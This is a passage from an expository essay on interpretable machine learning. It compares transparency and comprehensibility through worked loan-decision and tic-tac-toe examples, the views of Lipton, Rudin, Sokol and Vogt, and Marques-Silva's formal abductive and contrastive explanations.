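# Comprehensibility and Transparency in Interpretable Machine Learning

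## The models in question and the claim that they explain themselves

Interpretable machine learning deals with models whose predictions people can understand. Much of it concerns classifiers, which use facts about a case to assign it to one of a fixed number of classes. A classifier might label a loan application "approve" or "refuse", or a tumour "benign" or "malignant". Learning algorithms build classifiers from records of past cases, and the results vary widely in form, from a set of four short rules to a neural network with millions of numerical parameters.

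Researchers usually describe the four rules as transparent, meaning that a reader can inspect their inner workings and follow how an input leads to an output. Many also call them comprehensible, often without saying what this adds to transparency. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the field's roots to more than 200 years of regression modelling and to the rule-based machine learning that began in the 1960s. Researchers still dispute whether being able to read a model is enough to understand it.

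### One loan decision, written four ways

A bank might decide on loans by whether the applicant has a steady income, whether she has outstanding debt, and whether a guarantor has promised to pay if she can't. Each of these yes/no facts is a feature. The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values, which here contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points. *No silver bullet* (2023), a paper on whether models called interpretable really are, uses $\mathbb{D}_i$ for the domain of feature number $i$, defines the feature space as the product $\mathbb{F} = \mathbb{D}_1 \times \dots \times \mathbb{D}_m$, and defines a classifier as a function $\kappa$ that maps every point of $\mathbb{F}$ to a class.

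"Every" includes cases that are missing from the bank's records. The records may contain nobody with debt, a guarantor and no income, but the classifier still returns an answer for such a person, so a general statement about the classifier has to hold for that person too.

Say the bank approves applicants who have a steady income and who are either free of debt or backed by a guarantor. Then the whole classifier looks like this:

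| Steady income | Outstanding debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Nobody writes out such a table for thirty features, because it would have over a billion rows. People use more compact forms. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the answer to each test determines which test comes next:

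```
Steady income?
  no  -> refuse
  yes -> Outstanding debt?
           no  -> approve
           yes -> Guarantor?
                    no  -> refuse
                    yes -> approve
```

To get a prediction, a reader starts at the top of the tree, follows the branches that match the applicant, and stops at a class. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) states the conditions that most writers leave implicit: no path contradicts itself, every point in feature space fits some path, and no point fits two. A tree therefore gives exactly one answer for each point. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) explains that a tree also converts directly into if-then rules, one for each path from top to bottom.

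A decision list, or rule list, consists of rules in a fixed order. The first rule whose condition holds (the rule that "fires") gives the prediction, and the later rules have no effect.

1. If she has no steady income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if she has no outstanding debt, approve.
3. Otherwise, if she has a guarantor, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Rule 3 is false when read on its own. An applicant with a guarantor but no income is refused, because rule 1 applies first. Each "otherwise" means that all the earlier conditions failed, so a reader has to keep them in mind.

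In a decision set the rules have no order, and each one has to be true standing alone:

- If she has a steady income and no debt, approve.
- If she has a steady income and a guarantor, approve.
- If she has no steady income, refuse.
- If she has debt and no guarantor, refuse.

That spares the reader the "otherwise", but the rules can now contradict each other or leave some applicants without an answer. If someone shortens the last rule to "if she has debt, refuse", an applicant with income, debt and a guarantor gets both an approval and a refusal. If someone deletes the last rule, an applicant with income, debt and no guarantor gets no answer. Either way, the rules no longer define a classifier. *No silver bullet* reports that one earlier method for learning decision sets ruled out contradictions only among the cases in the data, so its rules could still contradict each other on other cases.

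A linear model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and compares the total with a threshold. For example, a model could give 2 points for a steady income, 1 for a guarantor and −1 for debt, and approve applicants who score 2 or more. The three approved combinations score 2, 3 and 2, and no refused combination scores above 1.

All four models agree on all eight applicants. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call two trees that agree everywhere "predictive equivalent" and note that the definition works for any pair of models. So one function can have several readable forms, which makes it less obvious what it would mean for a model to explain itself.

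### The claim

Guidotti and colleagues found that the literature recognises only decision trees, rules and linear models as interpretable. The usual reason is that such a model is its own explanation and needs no separate one. *No silver bullet* describes interpretable models in this sense as those "where the explanation is the model itself", then goes on to attack the idea.

Supporters state the claim with varying strength. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review for biologists, sparse linear regression (which uses few features) and short rule lists are "glass box" methods that raise no problem of intelligibility. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a paper of advice for data analysts, goes further, claiming that interpretable models "provide the reasoning process for each prediction". This version is more useful to argue about because it concerns single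 predictions. One can test it by checking whether a reader of the model can give the reasoning behind a particular applicant's refusal.

The loan example casts some doubt on the claim. If a model is its own explanation, the bank's one policy has at least four explanations, and the applicant gets whichever one the bank printed. That needn't worry someone who wants to know how a particular model computes its answer. But an applicant more likely wants to know what about her decided the outcome, and the answer depends only on the function, which is the same for all four models.

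### Michalski, Breiman and Rudin

The computer scientist Ryszard Michalski gave an early and influential statement of the ideal. *A theory and methodology of inductive learning* (Michalski, 1983) treats learning as a heuristic search through symbolic descriptions, starting from examples that a teacher provides. Such a search can find many descriptions that fit the examples. Michalski wanted the program to favour some of them, and postulated that its descriptions should be "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same observations. A person should be able to grasp each component as a single chunk of information and translate it directly into ordinary language. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) traces the notion of comprehensibility in machine learning back to this postulate.

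A loan officer could have written any of the four loan models, so all four seem to meet Michalski's standard. But that standard concerns what a description looks like, and a description can look like an expert's work and still be hard to use, as tax codes often are. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that comprehensibility is hard to quantify, so researchers normally measure a model's complexity instead. Guidotti and colleagues observe that in practice this tends to mean size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Size is easy to measure and presumably has some bearing on understanding, but counting rules doesn't test whether a reader understands them.

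The most quoted verdict on decision trees comes from Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped invent CART, a standard algorithm from 1984 for growing them. In his essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) wrote, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." His evidence was an anecdote. In the late 1970s he worked on a study of delays in criminal trials and used Colorado court records to grow a large tree that predicted the time from arraignment to sentencing. He showed the tree to the state's judges and explained it. One branch separated off District N, where cases took longer, but Breiman didn't comment on it. On his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

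The story shows that a person with no training in statistics can learn something true from a tree, but it is weak evidence for an A+. Breiman was there to explain the tree, and the judge picked out one split, which confirmed what he already believed. Nobody asked him why the tree predicted a long delay for a particular defendant. Breiman gave an F to random forests, which combine the votes of perhaps 100 trees, arguing that nobody can disentangle how so many trees produced a vote. Each tree in a forest is as easy to inspect as the one on the projector, so forests got the F because of how much a reader would have to put together. By the same reasoning, a single tree could lose its A+ if it grew big enough.

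Writers have also applied the label "interpretable" inconsistently. A contributor to Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog on causal inference, reread Breiman's essay and listed trees among the uninterpretable methods, along with forests and deep learning.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, built a research programme on this claim. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year, defines a black box as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. The common remedy is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and present it as the explanation. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be fully faithful. If it were, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. An imitation that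 agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can approximate COMPAS scores by using race even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin argues that interpretable models avoid this problem because they "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the models compute.

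She sets against COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

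According to Rudin, COMPAS and the short rule list have similar error rates on the Broward data. (Breiman thought readable models are less accurate in general, while Rudin thinks they mostly aren't.) The short list also requires fewer entries, which leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with over 130 of them will probably contain a mistake. A judge can also see what a short list leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She suggests a possible rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would forbid deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

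Rudin holds that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because what helps a reader differs from one domain to the next. She defines an interpretable model by constraints on its form rather than by a list of approved model types. These constraints make the model useful to someone or reflect knowledge of the domain. One might require that predicted risk never fall as some variable rises. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into its first principle: an interpretable model obeys a domain-specific set of constraints so that people can more easily understand the model, its predictions or the data. The constraints usually include sparsity for tables of meaningful features, but usually not for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

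The definition has the advantage that an algorithm can act on it. CORELS searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where $n$ is the number of past cases and the size is the number of rules. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of a rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. A price of this kind guards against bloat, which Rudin thinks is a real danger with older methods such as CART: they might use 200 conditions where five would do. So for her, being a tree is not enough. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes the models she counts as simple as small enough to fit on an index card or a piece of paper.

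Her argument about faithfulness is hard to fault on one point: when the model is its own explanation, the explanation can't misrepresent the model. But a reader may still draw a false conclusion from the model, or one that includes things that made no difference. The definition also doesn't settle whether the constraints have worked. Rudin and colleagues concede that a model which satisfies them may still not be interpretable enough to use.

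The table shows that the earlier loan applicant, who has a steady income, debt and a guarantor, would get the loan with or without the debt. But the tree tests all three features on the way to approving her, so someone reading the path would naturally give all three as the reason. Nothing in Michalski, Breiman or Rudin settles whether mentioning the debt is wrong or just unnecessary. By 2018, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton had questioned what "interpretability" means, and in the 1980s the AI pioneer Donald Michie had suggested that the test should be what people can do with what a machine has learned. This leaves open what a person must be able to do with a model before it counts as comprehensible, and how to check that they can do it.

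## What transparency guarantees and what it leaves out

The bank's printed decision tree is transparent in the sense that the bank hides nothing about it, so anyone who has a copy can check how it treats an applicant. Researchers disagree about what a reader can do with that access, and they often use the same words for different things.

### Lipton's three levels

Many later writers start from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton noticed that papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. One is transparency, which he treats as the opposite of being a black box and applies to the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that learned it.

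A model is transparent as a whole if it is simulatable, meaning that a person can take an input, go through every calculation the model makes, and arrive at the prediction in reasonable time. The loan tree is easy to simulate because no applicant needs more than three tests. Someone who can simulate a model can work out what it will predict for a given case and catch a clerk or a program that applied it wrongly.

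Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that people's cut-offs could differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and models can grow far beyond that range. He therefore denies that trees, rule systems or linear models are inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that simulatability can mean two things for a tree. The total number of tests matters if the reader has to take in the whole model, while the length of one path matters if she only has to compute one prediction. Path length grows much more slowly than the total number of tests. A tree in which every path has only 12 yes/no tests has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ leaves.

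Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one test in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A person can then say what a piece of the model means and object to it if it looks wrong. The requirement also rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed.

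Lipton warns against relying on this too much, because the weights of a linear model can mislead. Vaccination might have a positive or negative weight in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The weights in the bank's linear model can mislead too. If the bank changed the weights for income, guarantor and debt from 2, 1 and −1 to 4, 1 and −2, and raised the threshold from 2 to 3, the decision would stay the same for all eight possible applicants. Yet someone comparing the new weights would conclude that debt counts twice as much as a guarantor, although the original weights for the two were equal in size.

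In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several related problems in additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and which many writers call transparent. These models can be nonidentifiable, meaning that different settings of the parts fit equally well, so a reader can't take one curve as the only correct account of a feature's effect. Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in calling such models interpretable.

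Algorithmic transparency, the remaining level, concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The guarantee matters to a bank that retrains its model every month and wants to know that training will work reliably, but it is of little use to an applicant, who deals with only one finished model.

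Barredo Arrieta and colleagues order the levels of transparency so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton doesn't, and his definitions don't seem to support this ordering. A person can multiply and add three numbers without knowing what any of them stands for, so a model could be simulatable without being decomposable.

### Comprehensible but opaque

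Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, took up Lipton's complaint about loose terms. They searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in computer vision, language processing, neural networks and cognitive science for words like "explain", "interpret" and "comprehend". Researchers sometimes used these words for probing how a system works, and sometimes for relating a particular input to its output. Doran and colleagues used this difference to distinguish two kinds of system.

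In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand how the mathematics gets from inputs to outputs. This requires the system to be transparent and the user to have enough technical knowledge to follow the mathematics. A comprehensible system produces symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output, and these let the user connect properties of the input with the result. In one example, the symbols name objects in an image, and the user recognises them as things often found in a factory. She doesn't need to know how the system found them, so a comprehensible system can be opaque, meaning that its user can't see how it gets from input to output.

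Their everyday example is a doctor. Most patients don't know how a doctor turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis, but they can follow her when she points to a few high-level indicators. She should be like a comprehensible system to her patients, but with colleagues she can be like an interpretable one and outline the technical reasoning from the evidence to the diagnosis so that they can check it.

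Comprehensibility in this sense is a matter of degree, depending on how easily the user can make sense of the symbols. The definition has a serious gap because it doesn't require the symbols to describe the mechanism accurately. A bank could hide its model and print "outstanding debt" on every refusal, whatever the cause. Applicants would find the phrase easy to reason with, and some would pay off debts that had made no difference to the decision. Lipton raises the same worry about explanations people give after the fact, noting that reporters and social scientists have found admissions decisions whose stated reasons, such as "leadership" or "originality", disguised discrimination.

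Doran and colleagues don't think either kind of system produces explanations. Both leave the reasoning to users, who may reason differently depending on their background knowledge. They also say that rules like those in a decision tree show how a system decides but not why, which contradicts the claim that a readable model is its own explanation. They propose another type of system that would do this reasoning itself by combining the emitted symbols with stored domain knowledge.

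### The argument that transparency is not enough

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility. "Ante-hoc" describes models meant to be interpretable from the start, as opposed to black boxes explained afterwards.

1. A model can only be too complicated for somebody. Calling it interpretable or opaque presupposes an observer, and observers differ.
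2. An open model supplies information. To understand a prediction, someone still has to pick out the relevant part of that information and interpret it correctly.
3. Doing so takes knowledge that the model doesn't supply, both about how such models work and about the subject they deal with.
4. Some readers lack this knowledge, or reason badly with it. They can have the whole model in front of them and fail to understand it.
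5. So transparency doesn't guarantee comprehension.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. An open model specifies the class of every point in feature space, so anyone who has the model could in principle work out the answer to any question about its predictions. A hidden model doesn't guarantee this. But the guarantee is only that the answer exists, and a person may not find it after studying a printout of the model for an afternoon.

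Sokol and Vogt condense their view into a formula:

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}\,(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Context})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The expression is shorthand for the idea that explanation comes from reasoning about what is visible, in light of who is asking and why, and it can't be calculated. For a refused loan applicant, the visible part is the tree, and the context includes her wish to know what to change and her ability to follow the branches. She reasons by finding her path through the tree and seeing where a different answer would have led to approval. If she has never seen a decision tree, the context changes and the explanation fails, even though every branch is still visible.

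The formula comes from *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021), which has "Background Knowledge" where Sokol and Vogt have "Context". In both papers, an algorithm can do the reasoning instead of a person. Sokol and Flach add that simulating a process doesn't imply understanding it. They cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. Similarly, a clerk could apply the loan tree correctly and be unable to tell an applicant what decided her case.

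### Whether transparency is even necessary

Doran and colleagues say an opaque system can be comprehensible, while Sokol and Vogt say comprehension requires transparency. Part of this conflict is only apparent, because the two groups want people to understand different things. Sokol and Vogt call transparency a prerequisite for understanding how a system operates, in its parts or as a whole, and it is hard to see how anyone could understand this without being able to inspect the system. Doran and colleagues only require that the user can relate the input to the output.

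Some disagreement remains because one can learn true things about a prediction without seeing the model. Suppose the bank hides its tree but answers queries. It refuses an applicant with income, debt and no guarantor, then approves her when she submits the same application with a guarantor. She now knows for certain one change that would have got her the loan. Sokol and Vogt accept that such answers are truthful, though partial. Sokol and Flach go further and speak of transparent insights into systems that may be black boxes, so their version of the formula seems to require the insight to be transparent rather than the model.

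With eight possible applicants, eight queries would reveal the entire function. With thirty features this is impractical, and the applicant would have to rely on what the bank chooses to reveal. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) design a scheme for a lender that wants to give true reasons without letting competitors reconstruct its model from them. The scheme gives each refused applicant a rule that does lead to refusal, but may pad it with conditions that make no difference. If the model refuses everyone with an income under $5,000, a 19-year-old might hear that the reason was "income under $5,000 and age 20 or less". Zhong and colleagues count this as faithful, since everyone who fits the description does get refused. But the applicant may think she should try again when she is older.

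So the claim that transparency is necessary holds up well for understanding how a model works, and much less well for understanding a single prediction. What an outsider loses without transparency is the ability to check. She can't tell whether the lender's rule is true, or which half of it matters. (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev avoid this dispute by writing inspection of the model into their formal definition.)

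### Four models that pull the notions apart

Sokol and Flach count a shallow tree, such as the loan tree, as both transparent and explainable, provided that the reader can follow its branches and knows what the features mean. But even in this easy case, following the path didn't settle whether debt was one of the reasons for approving the applicant who had a guarantor.

A tree with 4,096 leaves is just as open to inspection. Printed at 50 lines a page, with one line for each test and leaf, it would fill more than 160 pages. A reader could still find any applicant's prediction in 12 steps, and each test could be as simple as "steady income?". But to find out whether a feature made any difference, she might have to search leaves scattered across the printout. Sokol and Vogt say that such a tree is still transparent but no longer interpretable as a whole. They add that most of it can be ignored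 when explaining a single prediction, and that an algorithm can compare two neighbouring leaves with different classes and report what separates them. This gives the applicant a short, true answer, but she relies on the algorithm to find it.

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test that should identify transparent models that people can't understand. It requires a verified account of every part of a model and of how the parts combine. A linear model with 10,000 features usually fails because, although each weight can be explained, the only explanation of the whole is that 10,000 contributions add up, which helps nobody. They group the 12 predictors of a heart-disease model into four clusters that make sense to a clinician, and show that this model passes.

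Merry and colleagues also accept decision trees, because each path is a readable rule and exactly one path fits any input. They state no limit on size, which looks inconsistent, since knowing that exactly one of 4,096 paths applies is about as informative as knowing that 10,000 numbers add up. They concede that a tree fails if nobody can say what a given path does. They also distinguish models that are explainable, because an adequate explanation exists, from models that someone has actually explained, so a huge tree may be explainable in their sense for years before anyone explains it.

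Small size doesn't guarantee understanding either. Sokol and Vogt mention a sparse linear model trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model, often a neural network, computes from the raw data. Such a model might approve an applicant whenever

$$2.1\,z_7 - 1.4\,z_{31} + 0.6\,z_{112} > 0.$$

For an applicant with $z_7 = 0.5$, $z_{31} = 0.2$ and $z_{112} = 1$, the sum is 1.05 − 0.28 + 0.6 = 1.37, so she gets the loan. Anyone with a calculator could simulate this model. But nobody can say what $z_7$ is, so the applicant learns nothing about her finances, and more reasoning won't help her. Lipton uses cases like this to argue against the belief that linear models are always easier to interpret than neural networks, which tend to start from raw features that people recognise.

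*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as roughly the length of a model's description, independent of the data and of domain knowledge. On this view, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of its constant, and the three-term formula should still rate well whatever its terms stand for. This definition may suit a physicist comparing the forms of equations, but it doesn't help someone who wants reasons.

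In the last case, the model stays the same and the reader changes. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, clearly meets all three of Lipton's levels, but that non-experts may need extra help with it, such as visualisations. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when given the results as probabilities, and 46% of the time when given natural frequencies ("8 out of 1,000 people"). Bell and colleagues found that lay readers can misread decision trees too, tending to take the feature at the root for the most important one. Other readers want the raw model. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a paper on design principles for healthcare AI, quotes an intensive-care clinician who asks for the equation to see the weights.

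This case best supports Sokol and Vogt's view. If the same printed model is clear to one person and baffling to another, understanding can't depend on the model alone.

### The opposing view, and how much of the dispute is verbal

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a transparent model as one that is understandable by itself, so a model cannot be transparent but incomprehensible. As a decision tree grows too large for its reader to understand, it first stops being simulatable, then stops being decomposable, and finally is only algorithmically transparent. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think their classification can also incorporate Doran's scheme.

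They call the audience the cornerstone of the subject, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition. In their summary table, they list regression models and trees as needing no separate explanation, but in the text they say that regression may need one for non-experts. A model that some people can understand by itself and others can't is hard to put in a single category.

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, see no practical need for Doran's separate category of comprehensible systems. They judge an explanation by its interpretability (whether it is clear and compact) and its fidelity (whether it is true to the model and complete enough to compute the output). If a model's workings are hidden, any explanation of it will probably be less accurate, and fidelity already measures that loss.

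The conditions that Markus and colleagues list rule out the bank's practice of printing "outstanding debt" on every refusal, since that explanation is unfaithful. They also rule out the 4,096-leaf tree, which is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself but far from compact. The three-term formula is harder to exclude because it is short, unambiguous, faithful to the model and complete. Markus and colleagues do say that interpretability describes how far a human can understand an explanation, and that usefulness depends on the user's expertise, but the formula would still meet the specific conditions they list.

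Much of this dispute is about words. Sokol and Vogt would call a tree that takes 160 pages to print transparent but incomprehensible, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would say that it is no longer fully transparent. They agree about what a reader can and can't do with it. Newer work has added to the confusion. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three terms but uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open path from input to output, whereas Lipton applied it to the learning algorithm. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey on large language models, calls a model transparent if its developer discloses the architecture and parameters, even if there are billions of them. Zhong and colleagues' phrase "interpretable but not transparent" is a contradiction in Doran's vocabulary, where interpretability requires transparency.

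The definition still matters, because if a law required transparent models, a company could meet one definition by uploading a file, but to meet another it would have to show that somebody understands the file. It seems better to use "transparent" only for models whose workings are open. Researchers can then investigate whether people understand a transparent model, which would be true by definition if transparency included being understood.

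Other parts of the dispute are about facts, which no definition can settle. Supporters of readable models expect that people who can see a small enough model will be able to say why it made a prediction. Sokol and Vogt expect many of them to fail or get it wrong, but their position paper relies on examples and other people's findings. Lipton's essay doesn't report any experiment on readers either. Sokol and Flach suggest testing understanding as schools do, by questioning the person who received the explanation. The examiner would need to know the correct answers, and for a question like "why did the model refuse this applicant?" that requires an exact definition of what counts as a correct answer.

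## Comprehensibility as answering why-questions by hand

In *No silver bullet*, Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev doubt that researchers will ever agree on a rigorous definition of interpretability, so they define a narrower notion, model comprehensibility. A model is comprehensible if a person can inspect it and, without any automated analysis, rigorously answer the question "Why did the model predict this class for this input?" A rigorous answer is a set of features that is "both sufficient for the prediction and irreducible".

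For the applicant with a steady income, debt and a guarantor, "because she has an income and a guarantor" is such an answer, since the two facts together ensure she gets the loan and neither is enough alone. The path through the bank's tree also includes her debt, but adding it makes the answer longer than necessary, so the longer answer fails the test even though it is true.

### What the definition demands

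The answer lists facts about the applicant and leaves out the model's internal details, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev assume don't interest most people who have to act on a prediction. Each answer also amounts to a rule that is true on its own, here "if an applicant has an income and a guarantor, approve", so a reader can apply it to other people. Rule 3 of the bank's decision list can't be reused this way because it is false without the rules before it.

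A set of features is sufficient if their current values determine the prediction whatever values the other features take. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) criticizes popular explanation tools for not guaranteeing this, and mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one. An applicant learns little from a reason that also fits people who got the opposite result. The definition of sufficiency includes every combination of feature values, even impossible ones, such as an applicant who is under 21 and has been retired for 30 years. Marques-Silva reviews work that excludes impossible combinations, which can make smaller sets of features sufficient.

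Sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve, because an answer that copied out the whole application form would fix the decision. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore appeal to Occam's razor and require that the answer contain no feature that a reader could drop while keeping it sufficient. It is debatable whether people always want such a minimal answer, but without some requirement of this kind every model would pass.

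The definition bans automated analysis because it is meant to test a claim made by supporters of interpretable models, that such a model is its own explanation. Programs can answer why-questions about trees and lists very quickly, but if a reader needs a second program to extract the explanation, the printed model hasn't provided it.

### Sufficient sets, abductive explanations and contrastive explanations

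Suppose a classifier $\kappa$ assigns the class $c$ to an input $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$, and let $X$ be a set of features. $X$ is sufficient if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c\big).$$

In words, every point $\mathbf{x}$ in feature space that matches $\mathbf{v}$ on all the features in $X$ also gets the class $c$. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set:

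$$\text{Sufficient}(X) \;\wedge\; \forall X' \subsetneq X.\ \neg\,\text{Sufficient}(X').$$

The name comes from abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Here the prediction is the observation and the feature values are the hypotheses.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, point out that the second formula can be checked by removing one feature at a time. Adding features to a sufficient set never stops it from being sufficient, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, at least one of the sets with a single feature missing would be too. A set of five features therefore needs five checks instead of one for each of its 31 smaller subsets, counting the empty one. An abductive explanation can be found in a similar way, by starting with all the features, trying to drop each one in turn,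 and keeping only those whose removal would let the prediction change. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed earlier is still needed after others have been dropped.

An applicant may care more about the why-not question: why did the model not predict another class, or what change would make it do so? A set of features $Y$ can change the prediction if

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c\big).$$

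This means that at least one point with a different class agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on everything outside $Y$. A contrastive explanation is a set that has this property and contains no smaller set that has it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who has an income, a debt and no guarantor. The refusal has two contrastive explanations, {debt} and {guarantor}, because she could get the loan by paying off the debt or by finding a guarantor. Its only abductive explanation is {debt, guarantor}, because the bank refuses anyone with a debt and no guarantor, regardless of income.

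When a feature is yes/no, an applicant who knows which feature to change also knows what to change it to. This isn't true of numeric features such as age or income, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that finding a contrastive explanation also yields values that flip the class. The formula doesn't ensure that the applicant can achieve those values, so a contrastive explanation might consist only of her age, which she can't change.

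Numeric features also complicate why-questions, because the formula fixes each feature at one exact value. Izza and colleagues give the example of a small tree for predicting reoffending and a 25-year-old with two prior offences. Age and priors are sufficient for the prediction, but "age 25 and two priors" describes very few people. They therefore also consider explanations that use the ranges tested along the path. Here, that gives "age 25 or under and two or three priors", which uses the same two features but covers many more cases.

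*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the definitions to models that output numbers. A user picks a tolerance $\delta$, and a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output within $\delta$ of the original. If a bank used a model to set credit limits, with a $\delta$ of $500, a customer's explanation would be an irreducible set of facts that keeps her limit within $500 of its current value.

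### A tree that tests five features when two are enough

The main worked example in *No silver bullet* is a decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards. A program called OSDT ("optimal sparse decision trees") learned the original tree, so the result can't be blamed on a learning algorithm that ignored size. The five features record whether player X occupies the centre ($x_1$), top-left ($x_2$), bottom-right ($x_3$), bottom-left ($x_4$) and top-right ($x_5$) squares, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

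```
Centre (x1)?
  yes -> 1
  no  -> Top-left (x2)?
           yes -> Bottom-left (x4)?
                    yes -> 1
                    no  -> Top-right (x5)?
                             yes -> 1
                             no  -> 0
           no  -> Bottom-right (x3)?
                    no  -> 0
                    yes -> Bottom-left (x4)?
                             yes -> 1
                             no  -> Top-right (x5)?
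                                      yes -> 1
                                      no  -> 0
```

On the board (0,0,1,0,1), X holds the bottom-right and top-right squares and none of the other three. Why does the tree predict class 1 after testing all five features?

The obvious way to answer by hand is to list the features on the path. The list is always sufficient, because any board that agrees on those features follows the same path to the same class, but here it is {1,2,3,4,5}, which just repeats the input.

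A reader who looks around the tree can see that the centre isn't needed. If X held it, the tree would predict 1 immediately. That leaves {2,3,4,5}, which is still too long. To test whether $x_3 = 1$ and $x_5 = 1$ are enough, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev hold those two values fixed and try every combination of the others:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_4$ | Test that settles it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
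| 0 | 0 | 0 | top-right: yes | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | bottom-left: yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | top-right: yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | bottom-left: yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | centre: yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | centre: yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | centre: yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | centre: yes | 1 |

The class never changes, so {3,5} is sufficient. It is also irreducible. If X gives up the bottom-right square, the board becomes (0,0,0,0,1), and if X gives up the top-right square, it becomes (0,0,1,0,0). The tree predicts 0 for both boards. They also show that {3} and {5} are contrastive explanations. There are no others, because the table covers every change that leaves both squares alone, and every row has class 1.

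Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think that most people would fail to find {3,5} by looking at the tree. They report no experiment with readers on this point, and there is a quicker method than writing out eight rows. Only three paths lead to class 0:

- Centre no, top-left no, bottom-right no. The board differs from this path at the bottom-right.
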